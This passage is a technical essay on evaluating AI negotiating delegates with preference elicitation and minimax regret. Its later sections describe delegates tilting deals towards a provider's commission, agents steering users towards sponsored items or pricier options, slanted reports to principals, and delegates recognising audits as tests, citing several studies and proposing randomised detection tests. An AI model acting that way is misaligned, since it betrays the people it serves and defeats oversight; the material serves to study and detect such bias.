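1. Ask each principal enough questions to fit a full utility function, and keep back some of her choices between whole deals to check the fit.
2. Hide all but one or two of her statements, give those to the delegates and let them negotiate.
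3. Score the deals against every utility function consistent with the statements that remain.
4. Score them again with the full function and compare the verdicts.

Suppose a tenant's full weights turn out to be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The grader had ranked four of the ten pairs of leases from her order of importance alone, and all four rankings are correct. C is her best lease, at 0.60. Maximum regret and the even average had both wrongly put A first, though A scores only 0.03 lower.

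The four correct rankings are not evidence of the method's quality, because every dominance verdict must agree with the full weights if those weights are in the set. A simulation with invented principals who answer truthfully would therefore show perfect agreement, and researchers would learn only how many pairs the method settles. With real people, each disagreement points to a mistaken answer, a bad translation or a utility function of the wrong form. Even 200 independent verdicts without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. The researchers should also ask some questions twice, because if a principal reverses a tenth of her own answers, that inconsistency limits how much agreement they can expect.

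Stand-in weights that respect the tenant's statements, such as the centroid, agree with every dominance verdict but also rank the pairs that dominance leaves open, so those pairs deserve the most attention. If the stand-in weights rank only about half of them correctly, which is no better than chance, the grader loses nothing by leaving them open. If the weights are right about 90% of them, she loses useful information by doing so, and should report the stand-in ranking with its error rate.

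We found no study that has done this for AI delegates, though a wider search might find one. Several studies have some of what it requires. Jansen and colleagues checked their test against seven simulated classifiers whose true order they knew, but they hid the population of data sets, not anyone's preferences. The organisers of the 2019 negotiation league could have scored their deals from both the partial rankings and the full utility functions and compared the results, although their principals were invented. Anthropic could build a set of utility functions from each five-minute chat in Project Swap, then count how many of the 45 pairs among the ten books the set ranks and how many of those rankings match the reader's own.

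## How quickly further statements settle the ranking

When a grader can't rank two leases, she can ask the tenant another question. Two figures show how much the answer helps. Resolving power is the share of pairs that the tenant's statements so far are enough to rank. Minimax regret is the most the tenant could lose if given the safest lease.

| What the tenant has said | Pairs ranked | Minimax regret | Safest lease |
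|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 10 | 0.30 | C |
| Her order of importance | 4 of 10 | 0.133 | A |
| Also whether she prefers A or B | 6 or 7 of 10 | 0.047 | The one she prefers |
| Also whether she prefers that lease or C | 7 to 10 of 10 | 0 | Her best lease |

Minimax regret falls faster than the number of open pairs. If the tenant prefers A to B and then A to C, the grader knows that A is her best lease but still can't rank B against C, or E against either of them. A delegate choosing a lease could stop asking at this point, but a grader comparing a delegate that signed B with one that signed C needs another answer from the tenant.

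Two comparisons are enough to find the best lease here because only A, B and C can be best, and each comparison eliminates one of them. With 200 candidates, the same method takes 199 comparisons, which is more questions than anyone will answer about a flat. So the grader has to choose her questions well and stop before she has settled everything.

### Choosing the next question

A cautious grader judges a question by its less helpful answer. Suppose the grader asks the tenant to choose between A and B. If the tenant chooses A, this rules out the equal weighting, where A's regret was largest at 0.133. A's worst remaining weighting is about (0.47, 0.27, 0.27), where C is worth 0.600 and A is worth 0.553. If the tenant chooses B, this rules out the weighting that puts everything on rent, and B's maximum regret falls from 0.40 to 0.047, which occurs at that same weighting of about (0.47, 0.27,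 0.27). Minimax regret is therefore 0.047 after either answer.

With 200 leases, finding this question by brute force would require the grader to recompute minimax regret for both possible answers to each of 19,900 comparisons. Boutilier and colleagues propose a shortcut called the current-solution strategy, in which the grader asks the person to compare the deal that has the smallest maximum regret with the rival that causes that regret. For the tenant, these are A and C. If she prefers A, minimax regret falls to 0.029, and if she prefers C, it falls to 0.050. The shortcut therefore guarantees a minimax regret of at most 0.050, which is almost as good as the best comparison guarantees.

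The strategy also never produces a question whose answer the grader could already work out, because as long as minimax regret is above zero, each of the two deals is better under some admissible utility.

The next table compares five questions the grader could ask after hearing the order of importance. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the first and second answers. Expected regret treats all admissible weightings as equally likely, and is 0.023 before any of these questions is asked.

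| Question | Pairs ranked | Guaranteed minimax regret | Expected regret afterwards | Share of weightings giving each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 6 or 7 | **0.047** | 0.004 | 64% or 36% |
| A or C? | 6 or 7 | 0.050 | **0.003** | 59% or 41% |
| B or C? | 7 or 5 | 0.133 | 0.015 | 20% or 80% |
| D or E? | 9 or 5 | 0.055 | 0.005 | 30% or 70% |
| Does rent matter more than twice as much as flexibility? | 7 or 6 | 0.067 | 0.005 | **50% or 50%** |

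Asking whether the tenant prefers B or C may not help. The possible tenant who would regret A most has equal weights, and the one who would regret B and C most cares only about rent. Both prefer C to B, so if the answer is C, both stay in the set and the worst-case regrets don't change. But the question settles the matter once the tenant has said that she prefers B to A. Judging questions one at a time can therefore undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

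Asking the tenant to choose between D and E settles a surprisingly large part of the ranking, although neither can be her best lease. If she prefers D, flexibility must matter a good deal to her, and the grader can rank nine of the ten pairs. A question can be useful even if no one would sign the leases it compares, as long as the choice between them reveals something about the weights.

Volume-halving methods select the question that splits the remaining weightings most evenly, regardless of regret. In the table that is the last question, which guarantees only 0.067. Market researchers use polyhedral methods based on this idea. A polyhedron is a region with flat sides, such as the tenant's triangle, and each answer cuts a piece off. Shrinking the whole region makes sense if the grader doesn't know which deals are attainable. If she does know, she may end up asking questions that only separate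 weightings leading to the same choice.

Bayesian methods average over the answers instead. The value of asking a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid a]\;-\;\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)],$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. With an even spread, the tenant prefers A to C with probability 0.593, and A is then worth 0.700 on average. Otherwise C is the best choice, at 0.600. The expected value after asking is 0.593 × 0.700 + 0.407 × 0.600 = 0.659, compared with 0.639 for choosing A without asking. The gain is 0.020, the highest of the five. It depends on the assumed probabilities, though, and the other two rules don't need any.

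A grader who is judging a deal after the talks has a further reason to depart from these rankings, because she already knows which lease the delegate signed. If it signed C, she should ask about C and A, since A is the rival behind C's maximum regret of 0.30. If the tenant prefers C, C's maximum regret drops to 0.05. If she prefers A, the delegate missed a better lease, although the loss could be anything from almost nothing to 0.30. (A grader who suspects the delegate of favoring the landlord may want other questions again.)

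### What the experiments found

Wang and Boutilier compared three ways of choosing questions in a simulated auction. A program had to bid low, medium or high on each of three goods, which gave it 27 possible choices and eight possible outcomes. It could ask whether the user would prefer a particular outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. They ran each method 40 times with utilities drawn randomly on a scale from 0 to 1.

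The most cautious method picked the question whose less helpful answer reduced minimax regret most. It did very badly, stalling within five questions in every run with guaranteed regret still averaging 0.8. The cause was the same as with B and C, but on a larger scale. Every available question had at least one answer that left the bound unchanged, so no question was worth asking by the method's criterion.

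A second method averaged the improvement over both answers, but it could keep asking questions that had only one possible answer. In the tenant example, this would mean repeatedly asking whether she prefers B to D. After 40 questions, the method's average guarantee was still only 0.18.

The third method, which weighted each answer by its probability, clearly performed best. Guaranteed regret fell below 0.10 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The actual loss fell below 0.10 after only five questions, so a program may recommend good choices well before it can prove they are good.

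The winning method used probabilities only to choose questions. If the probabilities are wrong, the program asks more questions than necessary, but its guarantees still hold. This suits a grader, who can use a guess about the likely weights to choose questions without letting it affect the grade. In a flight-booking test whose users had fairly similar preferences, rough knowledge of those preferences brought the actual loss to zero within four questions in every run.

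In *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues later tested the current-solution strategy on the far larger car rental and house-buying problems, with 45 simulated users for each. Each question was whether one number in the utility function was above the midpoint of its possible range. The strategy was to ask about the number with the widest range among those that affected the current choice or its strongest rival.

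For cars, with 150 unknown numbers, average minimax regret fell from 18% of the best car's value to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. For houses, with 100 unknown numbers, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120 questions. Asking that many questions would be easier to justify for a company negotiating a large contract than for someone renting a car.

The same experiments included a method that halves the widest range anywhere in the utility function. It has an attractive guarantee. With $n$ unknown numbers and an initial uncertainty of $m$ (the largest range in each group of terms, added up), minimax regret is at most $\varepsilon$ after

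$$n\log_2(m/\varepsilon)$$

questions. In the worst case no method can reduce regret faster. But with 150 unknowns, reducing this bound by a factor of ten takes about 500 questions. In practice the halving method was well behind the current-solution strategy, because it spent questions on cars that no company could supply.

Computing time mattered little. Finding the exact minimax choice for the car problem took 83 seconds per question, but stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions that were virtually as good. A simpler method, which considered only the cars with the highest possible value and the highest guaranteed value, took a tenth of a second and did nearly as well.

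The simulated users in these tests answered every question correctly. Boutilier and colleagues didn't test the version of the strategy that compares two whole deals, though they expected it to work well. The results are therefore better evidence about how to choose questions than about how many questions a real tenant would need to answer.

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) tested comparisons between whole options, aiming to help a homelessness agency choose a housing policy. They note that such surveys usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people. Their main method chooses each question to raise the lowest value the recommended option could have. They scored this guaranteed value from 0 (no questions asked) to 1 (full knowledge) and tested each method on 50 simulated people. The figures below are for the simulated person with the lowest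 score.

| Questions asked | Method aimed at the guarantee | Ellipsoidal (Bayesian) method | Polyhedral method | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Most of the improvement came in the first four or five questions. The polyhedral method did worse than random questions on this measure, although the measure favors a method designed to maximize it. Vayanos and colleagues also recorded the recommended option's actual position in each person's ranking. After ten questions, the average position was 4.3 with their method and 4.0 with the ellipsoidal one. So a grader who wants a guarantee should choose questions that improve it, but one who only wants to be right on average has less reason to.

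The choice between two kinds of guarantee had a smaller effect. Normalized worst-case regret was 0.53 after questions aimed at regret and 0.58 after questions aimed at the lowest value.

The researchers also tried fixing all the questions in advance, as in a paper questionnaire. The guarantee after ten questions was then 0.78. This is for the least favorable possible answers, whereas the table covers only 50 people, so the comparison with 0.91 probably exaggerates the benefit of adapting the questions. Adapting them should still help somewhat, because the tenant's second question should be about A and C or about B and C, depending on her first answer, and a fixed list has to include both.

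### Asking during the negotiation

A delegate can ask some of its questions after the talks have begun, when it knows more about what the landlord will accept. Suppose it asks about A and B beforehand, the tenant prefers A, and the landlord then refuses to sign A. C becomes the safest lease, with a maximum regret of 0.10, just as it would have without the tenant's answer. The delegate has used up one of the few questions she was willing to answer and learned nothing useful for this negotiation. If it had waited, it could have asked about C and E, which would have guaranteed a regret of at most 0.05.

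Baarslag and Gerding, who warned of elicitation fatigue, built a model in which the delegate asks questions during the negotiation and each question burdens the principal. At each stage, the delegate decides how much more to ask, and it asks when the expected improvement in the deal outweighs that burden. For the tenant, asking about A and C lowers expected regret from 0.023 to 0.003. A second question can't lower it by more than the remaining 0.003, so a delegate that counted the burden of each question as even 0.005 would ask one and stop.

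Waiting is also risky because the landlord may want an answer within the hour and the tenant may not see the message in time. Her reply is weaker evidence for the grader if the delegate has misled her about the state of the talks.

In some systems, the negotiation consists entirely of questions and answers. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) considers a data center that must divide its computing resources among several programs, each serving its own customers. A program can calculate the revenue it would earn from a given share, but each calculation is computationally demanding, so the central manager queries each program about only a few shares.

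More resources never reduce a program's revenue, so knowing its revenue at two resource levels limits what it could be at any level between them. In an example with two programs and 20 units, querying each at 10, 15 and 20 units is enough to show that the best division gives the first program between 10 and 15. The manager can then choose the division with the smallest maximum regret, and query the programs again if that regret is too high.

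The programs all work for the same organization and have no reason to lie, so they are more like the tenant answering her own delegate than like the landlord. As with the programs, each answer about the lease takes effort, and a rough answer about the few terms still in dispute may be enough.

### Why the last pairs take so long

More issues require more questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* proves that learning $d$ weights to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is because the number of candidate weightings to tell apart grows quickly, reaching millions with six issues and a precision of 0.05. An answer with three options can at best reduce the candidates to a third, so even one million of them take at least 13 answers. Each further issue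 adds about three more. These results assume additive utility. If a person's utility could be any function that rises with every score, the number of comparisons could grow exponentially with the number of issues.

In the heart-transplant study, real people needed about three times that minimum. The 26 volunteers, from academic communities, compared the results of different ways of allocating donor hearts. Each result was described by six figures, such as the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. The volunteers answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74, before the program found their weights to the required precision.

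People who didn't finish left after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them, so the results describe unusually patient people. A grader should expect many principals to stop after eight or ten answers, and should start with the questions that would help most if no others followed.

Answers can also be wrong. Each finisher in the heart study answered ten additional randomly chosen questions as a check, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers. Excluding "too close to call" answers raised this to 80.0%. Also allowing disagreements over options whose values differed by no more than 0.1 raised it to 93.6%. Most of the errors therefore concerned options nearly equal in value.

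Mistakes add up over a long interview. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, only about 13% of people would answer 40 questions without a mistake. A method for real principals has to tolerate mistakes, even if it then learns less from each answer. In the heart study's simulations, the researchers' method and a rival needed about equally few questions when the answers were perfect, but the researchers' method had 30% less error when the answers were noisy. Vayanos and colleagues instead allow a limited total error across all the answers, with a limit that grows with the square root of the number of questions.

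Near-ties are hard to resolve for a different reason: people who can't decide between two leases rarely mean that the two are exactly equal. Suppose the tenant's true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are then both worth 0.570 to her, so she can't answer the question with the best guarantee. If the grader records an exact tie, minimax regret falls to 0.02, with C as the safest lease, and her hesitation is more informative than either answer would have been. If "too close to call" means only that the two values are within 0.05 of each other, minimax regret is 0.053.

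The pair A and B stays unranked however many questions the grader asks, which counts against resolving power, but choosing the wrong one loses this tenant nothing. If a pair's values are within 0.05 of each other, the wrong choice loses at most 0.05. A grader who insists on ranking every pair will therefore spend most of her questions on the comparisons that matter least. She does better to set a loss too small for the tenant to care about and leave the remaining pairs unranked once minimax regret is below it.

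A language model might shorten the process by learning from what people say in their own words. In the heart-transplant study, 13 participants chose to explain their choices. The researchers gave three language models these explanations and the participants' answers, then asked the models to predict the answers to ten check questions. The best model got 73.1% right, compared with 82.3% for the fitted weights. When the models had the fitted weights as a guide, the best result was 79.2%. That is only four fewer correct answers out of 130 than the weights alone, a gap that could be chance, but the explanations didn't give the models an advantage over the weights.

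These models only interpreted an interview that another program had conducted. An interviewer that can follow up on an unexpected remark might learn more, for instance that the tenant moves often for work. The five-minute chats in Project Swap let Claude predict 61% of book comparisons, though books may be harder to compare than the outcomes of a transplant policy. In practice, the regret calculation could choose the two leases and the language model could put the question in ordinary words. The tenant would then have a natural conversation and still give the grader an answer she can write as an inequality.

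### When the tenant moves again

Suppose the tenant has said she prefers A to both B and C, which brings minimax regret to zero. Two years later she moves, and the new landlord will sign only two leases, K and L, scored on the same scales as before. K scores 0.9 on rent and 0.1 on every other issue, while L scores 0.6 on rent and 0.8 on every other issue. K is better for her if rent has more than 0.7 of the weight, but her earlier answers show only that it has at least 0.54. K's maximum regret is 0.16 and L's is 0.30, so minimax regret is 0.16, which is higher than it was for the first list before she compared any leases.

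A close estimate of her weights would have stayed useful. Let $w$ be her true weights and $\hat w$ the estimate, and suppose the delegate picks $x$, the best lease according to the estimate. If $y$ is really the best, her regret is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(s_i(y)-s_i(x))\;\le\;\sum_i (w_i-\hat w_i)(s_i(y)-s_i(x))\;\le\;\sum_i |w_i-\hat w_i|.$$

The first step holds because $y$ scores no higher than $x$ under the estimated weights, and the second holds because two scores can't differ by more than 1. If the errors in the three weights add up to 0.05, she loses at most 0.05 on any list of leases.

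This is why the heart-transplant study set out to learn the weights. The results an allocation policy can achieve change with the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice, and the researchers wanted preferences that would still apply after such changes. So they asked about hypothetical results that current policies might not be able to achieve. In the car rental experiments, the program had to choose only once from a fixed list, so asking about unavailable cars was a waste.

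The researchers then averaged the participants' weights and used them to train a new allocation policy on data from early 2019. In simulations of the rest of that year, it achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing policy. This is encouraging evidence that the weights can guide choices well outside the original questions. But the researchers also used the same weights to score the policies, so the test can't show whether participants would have preferred the new one.

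A tenant who rents a flat once every few years should probably get the short interview, with questions about the leases on offer. For a delegate that negotiates for the same person every week, it would be reasonable to collect 40 answers over the first few months. Many of them can come from choices the person has to make anyway, such as which of two offers to accept. The grader can add each one to the set as long as she also records which options the person saw.

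## How much room the undominated deals leave a disloyal delegate

Suppose the company that runs the tenant's delegate earns a commission from landlords, set as a percentage of the rent. It would earn the most from lease D, at \$1,800 a month. But A, B and C all dominate D once the tenant has given her order of importance, so a delegate that signed D would fail the dominance test. A delegate that signed lease B, at \$1,750, would earn the company nearly as much and pass, because some tenants who could truthfully have given the same briefing would like B best. It would pass even if this tenant cares only about rent and would have paid \$200 a month less under A.

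Checks for breaches of explicit duties would also find none, since the delegate leaked no secret and stayed within its authority. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. On that view, the commission creates a breach before the delegate signs anything. A grader who sees only the deal can't detect the conflict, but she can work out how much harm it could do.

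Many providers could have such an interest. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others have embedded their own agents in browsers and apps since early 2025. Several of these companies also sell goods or advertising.

### The worst lease that still passes

The slack of a negotiation is the largest maximum regret among the undominated deals. If $N$ is the set of undominated deals and $MR(x)$ is the maximum regret of deal $x$, then

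$$\text{slack}=\max_{x\in N} MR(x).$$

Minimax regret assumes the delegate picks the safest lease. Slack is the most the tenant can lose if the delegate picks the worst lease that passes the dominance test.

| What the tenant has said | Undominated leases | Minimax regret | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C, E | 0.30 (lease C) | 0.60 (lease A) |
| Her order of importance | A, B, C | 0.133 (lease A) | 0.40 (lease B) |

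Before the tenant says anything, the slack comes from deal A, because if she cared only about flexibility, she would lose 0.60 by getting A instead of B. Her order of importance rules that case out. The slack then comes from deal B, in the case where she cares only about rent.

Slack depends on the briefing and the market, not on the delegate's conduct, so a grader with a list of attainable deals can compute it before the talks begin. It is an upper limit on the tenant's loss, reached only if the provider favors the lease with the largest maximum regret and the tenant's true weighting is the one that produces that regret. If the admissible weightings are equally likely, her average loss from B is 0.090.

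A grader who knows how the provider makes its money can be more exact by finding the undominated lease that earns the provider the most and using that lease's maximum regret. If the provider takes a commission on rent, that lease is B, so the figure stays at 0.40. If the provider instead wanted its customers to get cheap flats, perhaps to advertise the savings, its delegate would favor A, and the tenant's maximum regret would be only 0.133.

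### Questions that find a good lease can leave the slack open

Slack generally falls as the tenant says more, but it can fall much more slowly than minimax regret. If she says she prefers A to B, minimax regret drops to 0.047, and a delegate looking for a good lease could reasonably stop asking and sign A. But C is still undominated, and a tenant who cares only about rent would lose 0.30 if the delegate signed C. If she instead says she prefers B to A, the slack is only 0.05.

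The table below gives the slack after each answer for the five questions compared earlier, and for a sixth about money.

| Question | Guaranteed minimax regret | Slack after each answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.047 | 0.30 if A, 0.05 if B |
| A or C? | 0.050 | 0.40 if A, 0.05 if C |
| B or C? | 0.133 | 0.10 if B, 0.30 if C |
| D or E? | 0.055 | 0.05 if D, 0.40 if E |
| Does rent matter more than twice as much as flexibility? | 0.067 | 0.30 if yes, 0.13 if no |
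| Would you pay \$300 more a month to have the best break clause and repairs instead of the worst of both? | 0.056 | 0.13 if yes, 0 if no |

The current-solution strategy picks the question about A and C, which is a good question for finding a lease. If the tenant answers A, however, the slack doesn't change. Her answer eliminates C, but B still beats A for a small group of tenants who give flexibility nearly as much weight as rent, so B remains undominated. A delegate that wanted to sign B could ask this standard question, get an honest answer and still have as much slack as before.

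Every question has an answer that leaves the tenant who cares only about rent among the possibilities. The slack falls far only if the same answer also eliminates the leases she would hate. The question about \$300 does this, because a tenant who refuses to pay gives rent at least 62.5% of the weight, and A then dominates all the other leases. If the tenant would pay, the slack is 0.133. The guaranteed minimax regret is only slightly higher than with the best of the other questions, so choosing this question to help an audit barely hinders the search for a good lease here.

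Asking the tenant a second question also works. If she has said she prefers A to B, asking her to choose between A and C leaves a single undominated lease whichever she picks. The auditor has a reason to ask this question, even though a delegate that only needs to guarantee a loss below 0.05 does not.

### How much discretion economists would grant

Economists have studied this problem since Bengt Holmström's work around 1980, with a manager in place of the AI delegate. The manager knows better than head office how much to invest, but he wants to invest more than head office would. Head office can't pay him to be loyal, so it decides which investments he may choose.

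*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves a version in which head office has no probabilities for market conditions and minimises its maximum regret. Only the manager knows the right investment, $\theta$, which lies between 0 and 1. The manager wants to invest $\theta+b$, where $b$ is his bias, and head office loses the square of the gap between $\theta$ and the amount he invests.

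No fixed list of permitted investments gives head office a lower worst-case loss than the better of two simple options, full discretion and none. If the manager has full discretion, he always invests too much by his bias $b$, and head office loses $b^2$. If head office instead fixes the investment at 1/2, it loses at most 1/4. It should therefore grant full discretion if $b$ is at most 1/2 and none if $b$ is larger.

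A random rule does better than either fixed rule. If the bias is 1/2, the best one reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.167. It always permits a low default investment of about 0.41 and never permits anything between that and about 0.59. Above the gap, it may permit a range of investments whose limits head office draws at random. The gap stops the manager from investing slightly more than the default whenever he likes, because he has to want a much larger investment before he prefers one above the gap. This rule is also optimal when head office knows only an upper limit on the bias.

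A tenant is in a similar position if she can guess that her provider favours more expensive flats but not how strongly. She could name a cheap kind of lease as the default and tell the delegate to sign a more expensive one only if it is much better on the other issues. This rules out leases that cost a little more for slightly better terms, since a delegate on commission can always find an excuse to sign those.

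The analogy is seriously flawed because the manager knows $\theta$ exactly, while the tenant's delegate doesn't know her weights. Discretion is worth granting because the agent knows something useful, and the delegate learns mostly about the landlord in the talks. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers's 2010 model is closer to the lease in this respect. An agent proposes a project, and the principal can check how good it is for her but never learns what else was available. She may do best to forbid some projects that would benefit her, because the agent then has to propose something better when he can.

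In *Aligned Delegation* (2014), Alexander Frankel considers an agent who makes many decisions and whose preferences the principal doesn't know. One of his solutions is a quota. A teacher who may be too generous has to give out a fixed number of each grade, and can then do no better than give the top grades to the best students. A firm that negotiates for 100 tenants with the same briefing could face a similar quota, such as 58 leases like A, 17 like B and 25 like C. These numbers match how often each lease ranks first if all weightings are equally likely. The firm's total commission would then be fixed, and it would have no reason to give B to the wrong tenants. But the numbers depend on an assumption about the weights that the tenants never made, and a quota doesn't help a tenant whose delegate negotiates only once.

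The tenant's problem is a choice from a short list, which *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) covers. The principal decides which options to permit, and the agent picks the permitted option with the highest sum of value and bias. The bias may be random, and the mathematics is the same whether it represents errors in the agent's measurements or the principal's uncertainty about what the agent wants. So whether a delegate is biased or merely inaccurate may not matter for deciding what to permit, though it matters a good deal for deciding whether to keep using the delegate.

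### Evidence that agents tilt

An agent's choices can be biased even when no one has paid or asked for the bias. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the emails or profile of an invented user and asked for recommendations on flights, health insurance and graduate programs. The 32 users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the models always chose from the same 200 options. Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at \$198 for a flight and \$284 a month for insurance.

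In the plain request, the user gives only her destination, so cheap basic flights and expensive comfortable ones are both undominated. The gap therefore isn't proof of disloyalty. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no clear meaning for the user's welfare, since someone with more money may well prefer a better seat.

The same researchers also had users ask for the cheapest option, which ranks the flights by price alone and leaves almost no room for a defensible tilt. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that averaged \$336 for wealthy users and \$128 for poor ones. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the request shrank the gap to about \$20, which suggests that much of their tilt depends on how much the user leaves open.

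Research agents analysing data show a similar pattern, because a data set usually permits several defensible analyses. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave the model GLM-5.2 the same evidence of harm under different labels. The model judged the exposure harmful in 100% of runs when it was labelled alcohol and in 12% when it was labelled a vaccine. The gap fell from 88 percentage points to 72 and then 54 as the instructions included more detail about the right analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with an assigned belief explored several analyses and tended to submit one that suited the belief.

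*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested two agents that were told to pick, from among the defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. Over 20 runs each, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, both within the range of chance. The first agent favored the hypothesis mainly in its verdicts, for instance by stretching the threshold for significance. A delegate might likewise negotiate fairly and then write a slanted report to its principal, and a grader who looked only at the signed lease would miss the slant.

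When there is a sponsor, the effect can be large. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalog and chose a book to keep. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were sponsored. *TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) reports that readers chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time after talking to a chatbot instructed to push those books, compared with 22.4% with an ordinary search page, and that most didn't notice the steering. Readers could also give up their book for \$1, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports no significant difference between the conditions on this measure. Sponsors gained a great deal, but perhaps most readers lost little, because many of the books would have suited them about equally well.

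Anthropic's October 2026 trial measured how much an agent's leaning influences an expert who makes the decisions herself. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked experienced analysts to judge whether an invented farming cooperative should expand its advice program. Fifty of the analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each made four choices between two reasonable methods, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. For each choice, the researchers secretly picked one option at random and told the agent to argue for it only as long as the evidence allowed, and without misrepresenting the data.

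The analysts chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. The final recommendation felt more their own than the agent's to 52% of the analysts, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

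The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent's options favored expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a one-sided p-value of 0.037 for this effect, which rises to 0.069 in the researchers' main model. The trial also covered only one task. Because the researchers deliberately amplified the agents' preferences, it shows what happens when an agent strongly favors one outcome, but not how often agents favor one without being told to.

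### Telling a tilt from an honest mistake

If a delegate signs B for a tenant who would have preferred A, it may have been serving its provider, or it may have wrongly guessed that she would move soon. One lease isn't enough to tell which. Over many leases, an honest delegate should err in both directions, giving some tenants too much flexibility and others too little, whereas a delegate on commission should keep erring towards more expensive leases.

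A grader who checks whether a delegate tends to choose deals that are better for the landlord may confuse weak negotiating with disloyalty, because almost every mistake about rent helps the landlord. In Project Deal, sellers represented by the smaller Claude model got lower prices, which benefited their buyers, though the model had no reason to favor those buyers.

Random assignment separates the two explanations. For each test negotiation in which, say, B and C are both undominated and attainable, the grader tosses a coin to decide which one carries a commission for the provider. The delegate learns of the commission as it would in real use, and nothing else about the leases changes. A loyal delegate then signs the lease with the commission half the time, even if it always prefers C or has badly misunderstood the tenant, because its mistakes can't depend on the coin. The grader doesn't need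 to know the tenant's weights, so the test works in the cases where dominance and regret can't show that a delegate is disloyal.

The stronger the tilt, the fewer negotiations the grader needs to detect it. If a delegate picks the paying lease 60% of the time, the grader needs about 200 independent negotiations for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt at the 5% significance level. For a tilt as strong as the 86% in Anthropic's trial, the grader would need about 15.

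She can often use fewer negotiations by running each one twice and changing only the commission. TourMart, Yao Liu's test for travel agents, uses similar pairs. A language model playing a traveler reads two messages about the same trip, one from a sales agent that knows its commission and one that only lists the facts, and a fixed rule turns its impressions into a decision to book or not. Liu analyzes the results with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which both messages led to the same decision. Two models played the traveler. With one, the decision changed in eight of 270 pairs, each time in favor of the sales message. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight agreeing would be $2\times(1/2)^8$, or about 0.008. The other model had a net shift of 7.7 bookings per 100 pairs. Liu chose borderline trips, where a message could change the decision, so the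 effect on ordinary bookings should be smaller.

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more versions. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used it on agents that judged whether investors can time the market. The agents saw the same data with either a neutral instruction or one extra sentence, saying either that earlier research had found a real signal or that timing was very unlikely to work. Claude Opus reached a positive conclusion 46% of the time with the neutral instruction, 61% with the optimistic sentence and 32% with the skeptical one. A grader could test a delegate the same way, with no commission, a small one and a large one.

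Some biases stay the same when the coin flip moves the commission. *LLM Biases* (2026) discusses two that belong to the model itself, one towards items in certain positions and one towards popular items. Neither necessarily benefits anyone, but a landlord who can pay to be listed first would profit from the position bias. The grader can measure that bias by shuffling the order of the listings. A preference that training has built in, such as one for the provider's own properties, also doesn't change with the commission. To detect it, she has to swap the owners' names between otherwise identical leases.

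A positive result shows that the delegate responds to someone else's gain, but not how much its principals lost. It also doesn't show that the delegate wronged any particular tenant, since a biased delegate will often sign the same lease a loyal one would have chosen. The test can also come out negative because the delegate recognised it as a test.

### Limiting the delegate's choice

The tenant, or whoever deploys the delegate for her, can also reduce the delegate's room for disloyalty beforehand, for instance by setting a tie-breaking rule. The rule could require the delegate to sign the lease with the smallest maximum regret. With the five leases on the list and the tenant's order of importance, that lease is A, so signing B would break the rule. A rule like this is easy to check and covers honest errors as well as bias.

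The rule's weakness is that its choice depends on which deals are listed. If the delegate never asks for a rent of \$1,550, A isn't on the list, and the rule selects C, which costs \$150 a month more. Adding a lease can also change the choice, as G did when it moved the minimax choice from A to C. The grader therefore has to establish from the landlord's side which deals were attainable, by replaying the talks if she can. The rule also prevents a loyal delegate from using anything it has learned about the tenant beyond her statements.

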